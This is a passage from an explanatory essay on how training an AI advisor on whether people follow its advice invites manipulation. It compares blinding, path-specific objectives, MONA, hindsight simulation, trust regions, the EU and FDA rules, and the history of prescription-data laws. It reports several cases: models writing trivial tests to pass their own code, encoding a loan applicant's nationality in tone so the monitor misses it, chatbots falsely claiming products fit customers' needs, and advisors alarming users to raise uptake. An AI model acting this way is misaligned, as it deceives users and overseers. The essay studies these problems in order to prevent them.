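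In the earlier example of 100 flagged patients with a forecast of 40%, clinicians treated 80 patients, and 16 of the 100 deteriorated. An evaluator who knows which patients were treated can tell the developer that the forecast was right. Training on that verdict doesn't reward the program for getting more patients treated, and the hospital can still distinguish bad advice from ignored advice.

The verdict can still reveal uptake. If the developer also knows that 16% of the patients deteriorated and that treatment prevents three quarters of cases, she can solve 0.40 × (1 − 0.75*u*) = 0.16 to find that the treated share, *u*, is 80%. The evaluator therefore has to withhold the raw outcomes as well.

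The evaluator's mistakes can also create new incentives. Suppose she believes that treatment prevents only half of deteriorations. She will calculate an untreated risk of 0.16/0.60, or about 27%, and mark the forecast as too high. If clinicians had ignored every alert, 40 patients would have deteriorated and she would have marked the same forecast as correct. Training on her grades would favor alerts that clinicians ignore, or forecasts that are too low.

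She also needs access that the developer cannot cut off, the issue in the later dispute over Practice Fusion's overseer. And when clinicians are ignoring alerts, someone other than the developer has to find out, as Penda's managers did.

### Delayed and aggregated figures

A developer could instead receive uptake data late, or only as totals. Delay prevents the running system from targeting people who have just refused. In the wording example, the advisor gave plain advice, then sent an alarming message to those who refused it, and reached about 90% uptake. It could not do that if it learned of refusals a month later.

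But delaying the data only postpones the reward for uptake. Training on months-old acceptances favors persuasive wording just as much as training on new ones. Delay does rule out methods like Cursor's, which need user responses to the current version of the model within hours, and it makes problems slower to fix. If Penda's managers had received their figures six months late, the 11-week study would have ended before they knew that clinicians were ignoring the red alerts.

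Reporting only totals hides which patient or wording produced a response but still lets managers see whether people are ignoring the advice. However, a developer could choose the most persuasive version from just one total for each. With uptake of 49.5% for plain wording and 80% for alarming wording, about 35 users per version would give her a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Pooling all versions into one figure would prevent that comparison, but it would also leave an analyst without the patient-level records she needs to correct the 40% forecast.

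### Leaving the user's reaction out of the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave the record alone and change what earns reward. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. Their example is a person's political beliefs, and a patient's decision about treatment seems to qualify too. A *path-specific objective* rewards an action only for what it achieves by routes that don't pass through the delicate part. In simplified notation, the reward for action *a* is

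$$U(a,\ Z_{\bar a})$$

where *Z* is the delicate part, and *Z* with the subscript is the state it would have been in if the system had taken some default action *ā*.

In the paper's toy example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the person were still there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. An advisor trained this way could see what a patient had decided and adapt to it, but would gain nothing by changing her decision.

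In the wording example, some users cannot judge plain advice and follow half of it, whether it is right or wrong. For them, the table compares an ordinary reward for outcomes with a path-specific reward, calculated as if they were responding to plain wording.

| What the advisor changes | Reward for outcomes | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Uses alarming wording | 0.32 | 0.20 |
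| Gives right advice 80% of the time, up from 70% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Presents evidence that helps users recognize right advice | 0.485 | 0.20 |

Rewarding outcomes favors alarm over more accurate advice, while the path-specific reward favors the more accurate advice. But the path-specific reward gives no credit for clearer evidence, which helps users most. A designer could try to exclude only influence that works through fear and keep influence that works through understanding, but would then have to measure the two separately. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that it is hard to divide the real world into variables and to observe states such as beliefs, and that deciding what counts as delicate is a difficult ethical choice.

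The method also needs uptake data, because someone has to find out how users respond to the plain wording. When effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone cannot identify the path-specific effect, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

Even a correct path-specific objective allows unintended influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested theirs on a recommender that earned reward for clicks and whose simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The objective slowed the drift in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random, and accurate recommendations made them drift faster by showing people the same topics more often. The method is safe only if the delicate part of the environment, here users' tastes, is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it.

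### Approval before anyone acts

A developer can also grade advice before anyone reacts to it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this in a more general form at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each step to raise the current reward plus the rewards expected later. MONA counts only the current step's reward, *r<sup>I</sup>*, and an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, *r<sup>A</sup>*:

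$$\text{ordinary: }\ r_i + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: }\ r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The overseer has to make the estimate without seeing what the step led to.

For an advisor, a step could be one message, which a reviewer grades before the patient responds. If the first message makes the patient anxious, and her anxiety leads her to accept the third message's recommendation, ordinary training passes some of the reward for her acceptance back to the first message, but MONA does not.

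The researchers tested MONA on tasks where a model could cheat by coordinating two steps. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that poor code would pass. With MONA, the model earned less of the training reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

In another task, the model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't detect it. The model trained with MONA did not do this.

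When approval was based on the result of a fixed model's loan decision instead of the overseer's judgment, the model being trained again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer rather than on its results.

Under MONA, a system can still gain by misleading the overseer, and a single flattering reply can still earn a high reward. MONA also loses good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they would rather improve monitoring and detection of such tricks. They designed it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

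### Feedback after simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose the opposite in *RLHS*. They argue that a user who rates advice on the spot is partly predicting how things will turn out, and that the advisor has just influenced that prediction. In their method, "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", a language model plays a user who acts on the advice and simulates the consequences, and the rating comes only afterwards.

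The main test used a simulated shop. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see each product's features. Chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that products met customers' requirements when they didn't. The simulated customers' ratings rose during training while their actual benefit fell.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained by one of the two methods. Buyers gave one rating straight away and another after learning whether the product met their requirement. The benefit was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

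| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. The comparison is good evidence for shopping, where a simulator can easily show customers whether a product has the feature they need. But the effects of medical advice can take months to appear, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage processes will need more elaborate simulations.

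Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe RLHS as a way to address flattery, which can occur in a single reply. They argue that for future superhuman systems, it is safer to grade advice before its consequences are known and deal with flattery by other means. A reward based on consequences also rewards any hidden plan that produces them.

The two methods also differ in who rates the advice. In the shop, the rater is a customer who can't check the chatbot's claim. A reviewer with the product table could have rejected the claim before anyone bought anything. When such a reviewer exists, approval in advance avoids rewarding the advisor for what it gets people to do. Feedback afterward is the better choice when nobody can check the advice beforehand but its results will soon be clear.

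Rating advice in hindsight, by its results alone, would favor alarming messages when alarm raises the average benefit, as it did for users who can't judge plain wording. A reviewer who read such a message in advance could mark it down for its tone, provided it did not alarm her too.

RLHS also shows that an advisor can learn to influence people without data on whether real people take its advice. It trains a chatbot by rewarding it for what simulated customers choose and experience, and the results also held for real shoppers in the experiment. A rule that only prohibited collecting real users' responses would not prevent this kind of training.

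### How uptake leaks back to the advisor

An AI advisor can tell from users' messages and medicine lists whether they took its advice, even when the developer hides the official record. It often needs to see these messages and lists. For example, when a patient writes that she took the tablet and now has a rash, hiding her message would keep the advisor from helping her.

Even an imperfect trace can be strong evidence that advice was taken. Suppose staff act on half of a program's infection alerts, and antibiotics then appear in the records of 90% of the patients whose alerts they acted on and 10% of the others. When a record shows antibiotics, the program can infer with 90% confidence that staff acted on its alert.

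A developer might use a second model to filter mentions of uptake out of the records. In the loan experiment, a model that was supposed to leave out nationality learned to pass it on through tone, and a filter for uptake could fail in the same way. The filter should be safer if its training doesn't reward it for what the advisor does next.

Clearing a chatbot's memory stops it from carrying a patient's refusal of advice into later conversations, but the patient then has to repeat her history. Blinding the advisor to uptake is much easier to enforce in training, where the developer decides which records affect the reward and can show an auditor the code. The auditor could also test for leaks by training a simple model to predict uptake from the advisor's inputs, but would need the true uptake records to verify the predictions.

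### Limiting how far advice can move people

Users who can't hide their decisions from an advisor can still limit how strongly they respond to its advice. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study a decision-maker whose advisor is honest with a known probability α and otherwise may send any message. The decision-maker prepares for the most damaging one. Her best policy is to set a *trust region*, a range of reported beliefs that she accepts as stated, and to treat any more extreme report as if it were on the edge of that range.

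Suppose a program can always detect whether a patient has an infection, half of such patients have one, and the program has an 80% chance of being honest. A nurse chooses a response from 0 (no infection) to 1 (certain infection), and her loss is the squared distance from the truth. Her trust region then runs from 0.2 to 0.8, so she treats a report of certain infection as an 80% chance. Her worst-case expected loss is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, compared with 0.20 if she believed the program completely and 0.25 if she ignored it.

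As α falls toward one half, the region shrinks until she ignores the program entirely. With more than two possible conditions, advice can be worth using at a much lower α, sometimes as low as one divided by the number of conditions.

Under this policy, the program gains nothing by exaggerating beyond 80%, whether or not it sees how the nurse responds. But she underreacts when an honest program is certain. She also has to know α, which is hard to measure for a real advisor. The model covers a single message, not a conversation. Dworczak and Smolin also find that the decision-maker would never choose to tell the AI her private information. This lends some support to blinding, although that information is her own evidence, not a record of what she did.

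A hospital can limit responsiveness through its protocols. In Henderson, for example, a protocol requiring a bedside examination before the large dose of fluid could have reduced the harm from a mistaken alert.

Another approach is to warn users about the advisor's tactics. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some saw labels that named and explained its manipulative tactics, and their beliefs moved 78% less toward the chatbot's goal than the beliefs of people who saw no labels. Because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, the experiment doesn't show how much good advice people would reject if the labels appeared by mistake.

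### Rules for systems that keep learning

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. It requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that in a feedback loop, a model's outputs change the distribution of the data it receives.

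The hospital that lowered its forecast from 40% to 16% because treatment had worked was in such a loop. Article 15 would apply most clearly if the program updated itself while in use, and less clearly if the hospital replaced it with a retrained version once a year. To find the loop, the hospital would need to know which patients got treatment, so complying with Article 15 may require the records that strict blinding would hide. Article 15 also does not directly address rewards for uptake. An advisor given such a reward could learn to pressure people into following accurate advice without producing a biased output.

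As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. National Law Review reports that an amendment, the AI Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744), came into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, including medical devices, the rules will apply from August 2, 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The European Commission must also specify which requirements it may limit for those products, so the feedback-loop rule could be weaker for medical software.

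According to Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, a system deployed before the new dates comes under the Act only if someone substantially changes it, or from December 31, 2030 if it is intended for public authorities. A company could therefore avoid the feedback-loop rule by releasing an advisor before those dates and making only changes that don't count as substantial.

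In a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer of medical AI tells the US Food and Drug Administration what changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The agency finalized its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

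A plan of this kind could state that uptake must not affect the reward. But a sensible-looking plan could still permit steering, for example by letting the ward model's vendor keep whichever forecast had the smallest error once in use. A reviewer would have to ask whether the error fell because the model described patients better or because it changed what clinicians did.

### When sales representatives could see prescriptions

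American lawmakers faced a similar question about human advisors two decades ago. Drug companies sent sales representatives to doctors' offices and bought records from data firms showing what each doctor prescribed, so a representative could see whether a visit had worked. According to the First Circuit's *IMS Health, Inc. v. Ayotte* (2008), these records helped representatives target particular doctors and tailor their sales pitches. An editorial in American Medical News (2006) objected to representatives who asked, "Doctor, why haven't you prescribed any of x drug?"

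New Hampshire, Maine and Vermont passed laws restricting the use of these records for marketing. Under Vermont's law, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011), pharmacies needed a doctor's consent to sell records that identified her or to disclose them for marketing, and drug companies needed it to use them for marketing. Data companies challenged the laws as restrictions on free speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc* reports that one federal appeals court upheld the laws in New Hampshire and Maine, while another struck down Vermont's nearly identical one.

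In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011), six US Supreme Court justices found that Vermont's law violated the First Amendment, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. But Summers and Steinberg (2016) point out in *Justices Weigh in on Pharma Marketing, Corporate Speech, Data Privacy* that the Court suggested a broader ban, allowing sales of the data only in narrow circumstances, might have survived.

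That reasoning creates a difficulty for laws on AI advisors, because the most useful compromises let evaluators and safety researchers see uptake but keep it from anyone who would use it to persuade people. Vermont's law drew a similar line between marketing and other uses, and it was struck down. An American law that barred AI companies from training on uptake but let others study it might face the same objection, though a court could treat training a model differently from marketing a drug. A company that adopts the restriction voluntarily does not face this objection.

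The American Medical Association (AMA) created an opt-out for doctors in 2006. Its *Physician Data Restriction Program* explains that a doctor can prevent sales representatives from seeing her prescribing data, which remains available for research and drug recalls. The AMA enforces this by contract, and companies that break the rules can lose access to its data on doctors. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Just What the Doctor Ordered* reports that an opt-out lasts three years unless the doctor cancels it sooner.

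The restriction covers only representatives and their direct supervisors. According to Medical Economics, employees who work on marketing, pay and research can still see the data. A company could therefore still pay a representative according to what a doctor prescribes, even though he can't see her prescriptions. He would still have an incentive to influence her, as an AI advisor does when its developer hides uptake from the running system but leaves it in the reward. Community Catalyst's *Prescription Data Mining* also objects that companies can still use the data to target their marketing at doctors who have opted out.

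Pharmaceutical Executive's *Small Percentage of Physicians Enroll in PDRP* (2006) reported that only about 2,900 of 800,000 doctors had enrolled as of July 2006, less than three weeks after the program took effect. So few doctors could hardly have changed national prescribing. Comparing them with other doctors would not reveal the program's effect either, since those who enrolled may already have been less receptive to sales visits.

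The state laws provide little evidence about prescribing. New Hampshire was convinced that the practice led doctors to choose expensive brand-name drugs over equally effective generics, so it acted before anyone could measure what would happen if representatives lost the data. Psychiatric News' *Courts Allow Data-Mining Laws to Take Effect in Two States* (2009) reports that courts let the New Hampshire and Vermont laws go ahead in June 2009, only two years before the Supreme Court's decision.

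The comparison with AI advisors has limits. A drug company wants its representatives to increase sales, while a developer can choose not to reward an advisor for uptake. Representatives don't need a doctor's prescribing record to learn whether a drug works, because researchers study that separately. But a record of uptake can help someone evaluating an AI advisor tell whether its advice was wrong or people ignored it.
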